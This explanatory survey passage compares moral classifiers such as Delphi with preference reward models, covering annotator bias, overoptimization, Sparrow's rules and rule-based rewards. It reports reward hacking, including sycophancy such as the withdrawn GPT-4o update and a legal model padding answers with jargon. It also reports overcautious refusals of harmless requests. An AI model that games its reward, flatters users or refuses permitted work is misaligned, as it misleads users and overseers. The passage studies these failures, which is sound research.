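Chidambaram and colleagues use regret, which is how far a reply scores below a group's own favorite. Adding 5 to all of a group's scores raises both replies equally, so the regret stays the same. In the example, the largest regret is 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so B wins wherever each group's scale starts. Minimizing the largest regret reduced it from 3.18 for a single ordinary model to 1.73 in the opinion-poll experiment, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment. But the rule ignores group size, so B would still win if the minority were 1% of annotators instead of 40%.

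### Personal reward models and the data they need

Developers can also fit a reward model to each person. Training a full-sized model for everyone would be impractical, so recent methods learn a small set of shared scoring functions and give each person their own weights on them. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights. A chatbot could then tailor its replies to each user. This seems harmless for length and format, the most common causes of disagreement. It is less attractive when a user's preferences conflict with truth or safety. Shirali and colleagues give that as a reason for training one policy for everyone.

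Freedman uses the personal models as a jury. Each model ranks several candidate replies, and a voting rule picks the winner. This resembles jury learning for moral classifiers, except that the jurors rank options instead of giving verdicts. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. In the three-reply example, it would eliminate C and then choose A over B by 60 to 40. The Borda count would choose B from the same rankings. Freedman prefers instant-runoff because adding a near-copy of a reply does not change its outcome, and language models often produce near-copies. In tests with simulated annotators representing the moral priorities of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing either the jurors or the rule could substantially change the result.

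All of these personal methods require data on which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairing each choice with one other choice by the same annotator is enough to correct part of DPO's error. If every type of user judges every pair, they can design a training loss that eventually finds the policy with the highest average score. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no such loss for training a policy directly can use the rest. To learn from the contested pairs, developers would have to train separate reward models, which is more expensive.

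Many older datasets don't identify annotators, but some newer ones do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the participant. Its 1,500 participants come from many countries and include samples chosen to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers encouraged participants to talk about values and controversial subjects, and didn't tell them what makes a reply good. Community Alignment (2025) is larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Its creators varied the values reflected in the replies, because annotators can't show how their values differ by choosing between two replies that reflect the same values.

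AI annotators are a poor substitute for people when the goal is to capture disagreement. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on just under 80%.

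## How does each kind of model go wrong, and how are its errors corrected?

Annotators can disagree honestly, but some labels are simply wrong, and a model can err even when every label is right. A label may be a careless mistake, as when an annotator means to call reading a partner's messages wrong but clicks "okay". Labels may also reflect a shared prejudice, as when most annotators excuse the act if a wife does it but condemn it if a husband does. Even if the annotators judge every case sensibly, the model may generalize poorly. For example, it may answer "okay" to "reading a partner's messages on a Tuesday" because it has picked up a chance pattern in the wording.

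A second annotator would catch most careless mistakes, but developers often can't run this check because much of the data for both kinds of model has only one answer per case. Random mistakes do limited damage, though. If annotators click the wrong answer a tenth of the time, the recorded share who call reading the messages wrong falls from 60% to 58%, and the share who prefer asking the partner falls from 90% to 82%. The gap between the reward model's two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, and both models still match the majority.

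Developers need a standard from outside the labels to detect a prejudice that the annotators share. A second annotator will agree with the first, and the labels used to test accuracy contain the same prejudice. An accuracy test reveals poor generalization, but only on cases like those in the training data, and the worst failures tend to come from inputs that nobody thought to include.

### Delphi's mistakes on unusual questions

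Delphi called "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. This is almost certainly poor generalization, since it is very unlikely that an annotator taught it that. Jiang and colleagues think that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions can flip Delphi's verdict on a terrible one.

Other mistakes show up only when someone compares two answers. Delphi called practicing the drums okay at 12:00 pm and 12:15 pm, but rude at 12:30 pm. "Rude" is defensible on its own, but it is inconsistent with the verdict for 12:15, since fifteen minutes can hardly matter. Delphi also called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay. Developers can look for contradictions like these without any labels, and the only moral standard they need is that like cases should be treated alike.

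Some of Delphi's errors were linguistic, as when it took "telling someone to 'break a leg'" literally and called it rude. Others were cultural. It called eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka normal, though many people there consider it unclean. The judgments it learned from may have been sound for the United States, but Delphi wrongly applied them elsewhere. American crowdworkers checking the answer might well have accepted it, so a plausibility test like the one behind the 92.8% figure could miss the error.

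### The human rights test

Jiang and colleagues used the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test Delphi for prejudice. They wrote 38 templates, such as "[group] have the right to equal pay", and completed each one with 213 identities, from "women" to "people from North Korea", to make 8,094 statements. They assumed that every group has every right, and counted each answer that conflicted with this as evidence of bias.

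Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105 of them. The failure rate was zero for gender and sexual orientation and 6.07% for socioeconomic groups, with poor and homeless people among the worst affected. Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy people and beautiful people. The researchers suggest this is because writers seldom mention such privileges except to criticize them.

The results depend heavily on how the statements are worded. "Poor people have the right to own property" could be a moral claim or a description of how the world treats poor people, which may be false. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", failures fell to 0.19%, or about 15 statements. Most of the original failures may therefore have come from treating moral claims as descriptions, rather than from bias against poor people. The count also includes simple misreadings, which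 the team could not separate from bias. The test can also miss bias, since a model could affirm everybody's right to equal pay and still judge a rude woman more harshly than a rude man.

### Repairing Delphi with more data

The team's first repair was Delphi+, a new model trained on the Norm Bank and on annotators' answers to 78,131 questions selected from those people had typed into the public demonstration. About 16,000 of these questions were on race, 13,000 on gender and 30,000 on other identities. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The table gives the percentage of failures on the original wording of the human rights test.

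| Identities | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Politics | 1.05% | 0.53% |
| Nationality | 0.97% | 0.28% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Disability | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Appearance | 0.20% | 0% |
| Personality, sexual orientation, gender | 0% | 0% |

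Failures fell by almost half overall, although they rose for religion, possibly by a single error. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed, going from 80.4% to 80.2% on the three-class test and staying at 98.0% on yes/no questions. The benefit of the extra data would not have been visible from the Norm Bank results alone.

Crowdworkers supplied both the Norm Bank and the corrections that successfully reduced Delphi's bias. If they had firmly shared the prejudices, asking them again would not have helped, so at least some of the bias must have come from gaps in the data, which Delphi filled badly. The 2022 version of the Delphi paper calls this an approximation of a "top-down" repair, because the researchers chose the topics but left the answers to annotators. This kind of repair can't remove a prejudice that the annotators would repeat when asked directly.

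### Repairing Delphi with rules

The second repair adds written moral principles to Delphi's verdicts. The team took ten principles, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use in everyday decisions. They do not endorse Gert's theory and say other sets of rules would also work.

The hybrid system first rewords the question in several ways and splits it into parts. Delphi judges the original, the rewordings and the parts. Another program lists likely causes and effects of the act, and the system searches these for words connected with the ten principles, such as words about killing or pain. Each principle that applies produces further judgments.

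The system then looks for conflicts among all these judgments and decides which to keep by maximizing

(total weight of the judgments it keeps) + (number of conflicting pairs from which it drops at least one)

Delphi's verdicts on the original question and its rewordings each have a weight of 3, and all other judgments have a weight of 1. Dropping a verdict on the original question loses 3 points but gains 1 point for each conflict it resolves, so the verdict is dropped only if it conflicts with more than three of the judgments that are kept. The majority of the remaining judgments determines the answer.

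For example, Delphi called "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but it called both "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" and "mass genocide" bad. The rules against killing gave the same result, and the hybrid system's answer was "bad". A reader can also see which judgments led to that answer, which is impossible with Delphi alone.

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally extreme questions from the demonstration, chosen because they had been difficult for Delphi. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on these questions but fell by 2.0 on a sample of the Norm Bank. Five annotators decided the correct answers to the extreme questions by majority vote, so the gain is good evidence that rules catch wild generalizations, but it can't show that they catch a prejudice most annotators share. The loss on the Norm Bank doesn't show whether the rules or the labels were wrong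 in those cases.

### Why a reward model's errors spread

When Delphi labels genocide acceptable, the person who asked sees the mistake. A reward model's mistakes are harder to see and do more damage, because training steers the policy toward whatever scores well. If the reward model scores a rare reply too highly, training can make it the policy's usual answer.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three replies to one prompt. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model's score is a weighted average of acceptability (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%). If only the third reply has this feature, at full strength, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst reply scores highest. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy, in which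 a smaller β means stronger optimization.

| Training | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light training helps, because the reward model correctly scores the first reply above the second, and those two replies make up nearly all of the starting model's output. Heavier training keeps raising the score while the replies get worse, a failure called overoptimization.

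### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

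The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the whole decline came from poor generalization, and careful, unprejudiced annotators would not have prevented it.

The decline followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The researchers used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score was

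best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a / 2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked only like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

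Gao and colleagues also worked out what purely random errors would do. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings on average

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

points of real quality. If the errors have a third of the variance of the quality, that is 0.75. Optimization then delivers less than the score promises, but true quality never falls. Since it did fall in the experiment, the errors must have been of another sort. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a reward model which overrates every reply by the same amount does no harm at all. What matters is whether its errors favor the replies that optimization selects.

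### Slowing the decline

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles ln M and raises the gain by only about 41%. If developers raise K beyond roughly ln M, they risk overoptimization without getting anything in return. The same law holds when annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise. That agrees with the calculation at the start of this section, in which random mistakes weakened the signal but didn't reverse it.

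Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest replies and retrain the reward model on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the one before. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

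These errors can also be hard to detect. During training, developers normally watch the reward and the KL divergence, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look normal while the replies get worse, and that only a separate evaluation will show the decline. The Delphi team also needed a separate evaluation to detect prejudice, but the need is more urgent here because every further training step can make the problem worse.

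### When annotators reward the wrong thing

Some errors begin with the annotators. The best-known is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Optimizing a model's replies against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

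Annotators share this bias, so adding more of the same kind won't remove it. In the running example, most annotators might prefer a reply that tells the suspicious user "you deserve to know" over one that questions the suspicion. Delphi's annotators had less opportunity for this mistake because they mostly judged descriptions of acts, with no user hoping for a particular answer.

Reward models can also exaggerate what annotators like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) made pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and AI judges chose the reply with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, often when people did not. Retraining on examples in which that reply was marked as worse reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

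### Values that come from neither annotators nor labels

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the Llama model's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma model's was "Love".

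The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a mistake, but if the same human choices produce different values in different models, those choices can't be the source of the difference.

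Delphi could have the same problem. Its near-identical scores from two starting models don't rule this out. One of those models is a version of the other, and the Norm Bank might not reveal a difference in values anyway.

### Reward models on moral and social questions

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies on moral and social material, including Moral Stories and ETHICS, two of Delphi's sources. They examined five leading reward models in detail. Given a situation from Moral Stories and two possible actions, these five models scored the action that follows a social norm above the one that breaks it 88% to 95% of the time, although the prompt did not state the norm. Reward models evidently learn a good deal about everyday morality, even though little of their training data concerns it.

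The same five models all favored gender stereotypes, scoring a stereotypical continuation of a text above an anti-stereotypical one in 52% to 67% of pairs. All five favored anti-stereotypical continuations for religion, and four did for race. One model looked almost neutral overall only because its bias toward stereotypes on gender and occupation canceled out its bias against them on race and religion.

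Across 24 models, the score on the original RewardBench, a general benchmark, correlated strongly with accuracy on Moral Stories (0.76) and ETHICS (0.78), but had almost no correlation with the size of the gender bias on a second test (−0.09). Correcting a bias can also go too far. One model that strongly avoided stereotypes preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs.

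These results depend heavily on the format of the question, much as Delphi's verdicts did. One model picked the acceptable act in only 39% of matched ETHICS pairs under the standard prompt, but in 99.6% when the prompt explained what to look for. The low score is therefore weak evidence about what the model had learned, but it still matters because a policy trains on the scores that the reward model gives in practice. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any policies, so they could not measure how far the stereotypes would spread.

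Twelve of 16 dedicated reward models significantly favored gender stereotypes and none significantly favored the reverse, which suggests a common source. That source could be a prejudice many annotators share or the text used to train the underlying language models.

### Would a policy exploit a moral classifier?

Delphi's errors stay contained mainly because developers don't optimize other models against it. Gao and colleagues expect the same problem with any fixed model that developers do optimize against, including discriminators (a type of classifier) as well as reward models. The form of the reward also matters, however.

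Suppose a classifier accepts the first of the three replies above, rejects the second and wrongly accepts the third. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the two accepted replies get the same reward. The formula then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 49 to 2. However small β becomes, the best policy writes the bad reply only about 4% of the time. Average acceptability rises to 0.88, whereas it fell to 0.40 with the reward model in the earlier example.

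The protection disappears if developers use the classifier's probability of "okay" as the reward, which they may want to do because it gives the policy more to learn from. If the classifier is 99% sure that the bad reply is okay and 90% sure that the good one is, hard optimization again selects the bad reply. Even with plain verdicts, the protection holds only for the ideal policy. A real training run can settle on any reply that the classifier accepts, and if that "okay" is false, switching to a good reply would not raise the reward.

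Similar problems have appeared with other training signals. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users gave those ratings to single replies rather than comparing replies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small legal-reasoning model that learned to write longer answers with more citations and jargon while its accuracy fell. A diagnostic score meant to catch this behavior also rose.

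The direct evidence on Delphi is much milder. When the team used Delphi to choose among candidate sentences for short stories, people rated the stories as more considerate and no worse written. But choosing among a few sentences that a language model has already written gives little opportunity to exploit Delphi's errors. A policy trained long enough to win Delphi's approval could learn to add phrases like "if it creates jobs".

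## Can the two be combined, and what do current AI systems use?

Several developers have combined verdicts and preferences in one system. A moral classifier can block an action, determine how much another model learns from an example, pick among finished replies, or add its verdict to a reward model's score. Researchers have tried using one to block actions in computer games.

### Steering agents in text adventures

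Games often award points for theft and violence, so a program that learns to score well may also learn to behave badly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) studied this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom. The player types commands, and the game describes what happens. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labeling morally relevant events with a severity from 1 to 3. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

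The researchers started with an existing game-playing agent. A small language model suggests commands, and a second network estimates how many points each will eventually bring, a number called the Q-value. They added a moral classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on ETHICS, which read each command as a short sentence beginning with "I". The agent then chose commands by an adjusted value:

adjusted value = Q-value − 10 × (1 if the classifier calls the command immoral, 0 if not)

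A penalty of 10 is large enough to work as a ban. The researchers also tried subtracting the classifier's probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and reducing the reward after a bad action instead of banning it beforehand. In some runs they replaced the classifier with the correct labels from the source code. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the agent's harms to others in one playthrough, averaged over the games. The last column gives the percentage of available points the agent earned.

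| Moral signal | Immorality | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier's verdict as a ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier's probability as a penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier's verdict in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Correct labels as a ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Correct labels in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The ban reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. With correct labels it reduced immorality by 96%, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier's accuracy on a hard set of ETHICS questions was only 63.4%. Using verdicts to ban commands worked better than adding them to the reward, even when every verdict was correct. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the reward has the advantage of arriving after the action, so it can reflect the consequences. The classifier saw only the command. The agents also earned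 less than 4% of the points, so the results don't show whether a capable agent would find harmful commands that the classifier misses.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi in the same games. Running a model with billions of parameters at every step would have taken too much computing, so they consulted Delphi before play began. They had transcripts of people and programs playing other games, from which the small language model learns what commands to suggest. Delphi judged each command in its context, and the researchers multiplied the training loss for that example by a constant and by

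1 − P(bad)

A command that Delphi rates as 90% likely to be bad has a tenth of the influence of one it rates as 0% likely to be bad. The resulting agent, GALAD, rarely generates the worst commands and doesn't need a moral classifier while it plays.

GALAD's harm score was 1.26, 15% lower than the 1.48 for the agent with the ETHICS-based ban. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction, which refers to harm relative to progress in the game (0.33, down from 0.44). These scores ignore severity and include harm to the agent itself, so they are not comparable with those in the table. GALAD also earned slightly more points. When the older agent learned from the same enlarged set of transcripts as GALAD, its harm score rose to 2.16, which makes GALAD's advantage look larger. But the two agents differ in both the classifier and the way they use it, so we can't tell from this experiment how much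 of the improvement is due to Delphi.

Adding a penalty from a smaller version of Delphi to GALAD's reward raised its harm to 1.53 and reduced the points it earned from 3.76% to 2.45%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that teaching an agent in advance what not to do is easier than making it balance two goals during training. Their measure of harm is imperfect, though. Crowdworkers who read 210 of the labeled moments in context agreed with the good-or-bad label only 67% of the time.

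### Steering conversations and stories

Chatbots in 2022 often went along with whatever a user told them. GPT-3, for example, condoned the behavior of a user who wrote "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone". For *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected 58,137 conversations in which GPT-3 played a person who says troubling things and crowdworkers wrote constructive replies. They used the conversations to train Canary, a model that labels how much caution a conversation needs and writes a relevant rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others."

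The best version of Canary was first trained on Delphi's Norm Bank. It gave the right safety label 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the same T5 model without that training. Kim and colleagues then put Canary's rules of thumb into the prompt of an ordinary language model. They used no reward and did not change the language model. On 600 conversations that Canary had flagged, people preferred the replies written with its rules two to three times as often as those written without them.

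GPT-3 with Canary also did about as well overall as the preference-trained Instruct GPT-3, and better at encouraging considerate behavior. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches, but Canary had an advantage because it had trained on conversations of exactly this type. Instruct GPT-3 also improved when it received Canary's rules, so preference training had not made the rules redundant.

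A GPT-2 model wrote five-sentence stories, and Delphi's only role was to pick the most morally positive of several candidate sentences at each step. On 100 stories, people rated the results 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives for qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty. One of the alternatives chose sentences by how positive they sounded, so Delphi was doing more than making the stories cheerful. After Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 examples of hate speech, it detected such speech better than UNICORN and T5, by about 4% on one test and about 6% on another.

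### Sparrow's two models

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is the clearest case of the two kinds of model being used together. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow with 23 written rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and two sets of human judgments.

In one task, people picked the best of several replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In the other, a participant saw one rule, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind used these verdicts to train a classifier that takes a conversation and a rule and outputs the probability of a violation. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward was the preference score plus the average score for following the rules, with both on a common scale. The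 policy also received small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies.

Sparrow also used both models when it answered. It drafted eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest value of

P(this reply beats an average reply) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the reply follows each of the n rules. The first factor comes from the preference model by the Bradley–Terry formula. The second is a kind of average, and it is surprisingly forgiving. Suppose that a reply has only a 1% chance of complying with one of 23 rules and certainly complies with the rest. The second factor is then 0.82, so the reply can still win if people like it enough. With a 70% chance of beating an average reply, it scores 0.57, ahead of a blameless average reply at 0.50. Sparrow's rules therefore count against a reply without ruling it out.

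Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and people preferred its replies to those of earlier versions. When DeepMind trained Sparrow only on preferences, people liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores brought violations back down.

Specific rules also produced better judgments than a general one. Agreement between raters on whether a conversation broke any specific rule was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on a single rule against harmful statements was 0.37. A classifier that considered each rule separately ranked a violating conversation above a harmless one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on the same conversations with one overall label. But a list of rules misses some harms. In at least 19 of the 566 conversations where people looked for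 harm in general, they found a kind that no rule covered.

Sparrow did not get better at following the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distressing material. They also suspect that the people choosing the best reply, many of whom had never worked with the rules, sometimes picked one that broke them. If so, the preference data would have rewarded replies that the rule data penalized.

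Some measures of bias got worse. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 is neutral and 1 is always stereotypical, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Rules about single replies can't fully prevent this, because a chatbot that never says women make poor scientists could still rarely mention a woman when asked about famous scientists.

### Verdicts that give a preference score a zero

Other developers have trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. During training, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was risky or the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Both reward models learned from comparisons between replies, so Meta had to choose the cutoff itself.

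Safe RLHF, from the same year, gets its cutoff from annotators, who judged which of two replies was more harmful and whether each was harmful at all. The developers fitted a single "cost" score to both kinds of judgment, with harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. The policy then learned to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. Sparrow's preference model uses a simpler version of this method. Raters could mark all the replies in a comparison as poor, and training then pushed those replies' scores below zero.

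These models are trained on verdicts as well as comparisons, so the objection that comparisons can't separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones doesn't apply to them. Collecting the verdicts means asking every annotator a second question.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI replaced most of the human safety verdicts with a language model's. In the method of Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, researchers break a safety policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgmental language". A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

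preference score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

where the p's are mostly these probabilities and the w's are weights. The preference score comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. If a request should be refused, the unacceptable reply complies with it. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly. The method therefore uses verdicts to describe each reply and comparisons between replies to set each verdict's weight. People labeled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

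For the comparison below, members of the research team evaluated the replies without knowing which model had written each one. The last column, F1, combines the other two into one score.

| Training data | Replies free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
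| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Human ratings made the model safest but also led it to refuse about 15% of harmless requests. The first row's F1 score is nearly as high as the third's, but on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained only for helpfulness avoided disallowed content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the one trained with rule-based rewards. The model trained with human ratings avoided it almost 100% of the time, so rule-based rewards resulted in somewhat less safety but fewer needless refusals.

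The human annotators rated replies from 1 to 7 under the same policies, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons to train a reward model. Much of the trouble arose in that conversion, so the result above doesn't show that verdicts work better than preferences. The first model trained this way refused every harmless request in the test, and the researchers had to repair the data. Mu and colleagues argue that putting the rules directly into the reward avoids the detail lost in conversion. They also mention annotators who favored replies giving a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

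In its list of statements, OpenAI treats language that criticizes a user's morals, such as "That request is reprehensible," as a flaw in a refusal. Delphi's whole output is judgments of that type. Kim and colleagues wanted chatbots to object politely to bad behavior, while OpenAI wanted refusals to give a brief apology without a lecture.

### What laboratories use now

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Since then, the leading laboratories have relied more and more on long written documents and used language models to apply them.

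OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. For its reasoning models, it introduced deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the text of the safety rules and a grader with access to the same rules scores its replies.

In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method, a language model compared two replies according to a written principle, and a reward model learned from those comparisons. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model too much discretion. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behavior the company wants. Anthropic says Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies.

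A grader can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply, either to mark one reply against each criterion or to decide which of two replies meets the criteria better. To train Kimi K2, released in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the model use rubrics to compare pairs of its own replies on tasks where no program could check the answer.

Classifiers also remain in use after a model is trained. In May 2025 Anthropic began running them on its strongest model's conversations to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers were trained on examples that language models wrote to illustrate a list of allowed and forbidden content. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that takes a policy as input along with the text to judge, so developers can change the policy without retraining the classifier. Sparrow's rule classifier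 worked similarly, but it needed human judgments to learn its rules.

| System | Signal | Whose judgment it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket agent | Verdict | Annotators of ETHICS |
| GALAD | Verdict | Crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank |
| Canary | Verdict, with a rule | Crowdworkers |
| Sparrow | Both | Paid raters, using rules by DeepMind and its advisers |
| Rule-based rewards | Both | Annotators for helpfulness; a grader applying OpenAI's policy for safety |
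| Deliberative alignment | Verdict, as a score | A grader applying OpenAI's policy |
| Claude's constitution | Comparisons, among other data | Claude, applying Anthropic's document |
| Kimi K2's rubrics | Comparison | The model itself, applying mainly Moonshot's criteria |
| Anthropic's deployment classifiers | Verdict | Language models, applying Anthropic's list |

### Why Delphi did not become a standard part

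Researchers have published some of the reasons. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that a model of Delphi's size needed too much computation to run at every step. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, write that it "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. Mu and colleagues explain that human labels in general suit a safety team poorly because they are expensive and go out of date when the policy changes.

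Cost can't be a large laboratory's main reason. OpenAI found it practical to run its grader during training, even though the grader was comparable in size to GPT-4 and presumably far larger than Delphi.

The rest is inference, but a few explanations seem likely. Delphi judges a short description of an act, while a laboratory needs to judge a reply, often a long one. To use Delphi, the laboratory would first have to describe the reply as an act, and it might make most of the moral judgment in choosing the words. "Answering a chemistry question" and "explaining how to make a nerve agent" could describe the same reply.

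General language models also became good enough to do the job from written instructions. In the tests by Mu and colleagues, the smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. In 2021, the Delphi team reasonably believed that AI could not follow abstract directives, and this was a large part of the case for training a special model on examples. Once a general model can apply a rule, developers can change its verdicts by editing the rule, whereas Delphi needs new data and more training.

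Finally, Delphi is best at predicting what American crowdworkers would say, while a company that is responsible for its chatbot probably wants to apply its own policy. Using its own policy gives the company more control but makes the judgments less representative, because a few employees and advisers settle questions that Delphi's developers left to crowdworkers. Glaese and colleagues recognized this problem with their own rules. They call for users and affected groups to help write such rules, and warn that the same training could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

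## Which published objections apply to Delphi, to reward models, or to both?

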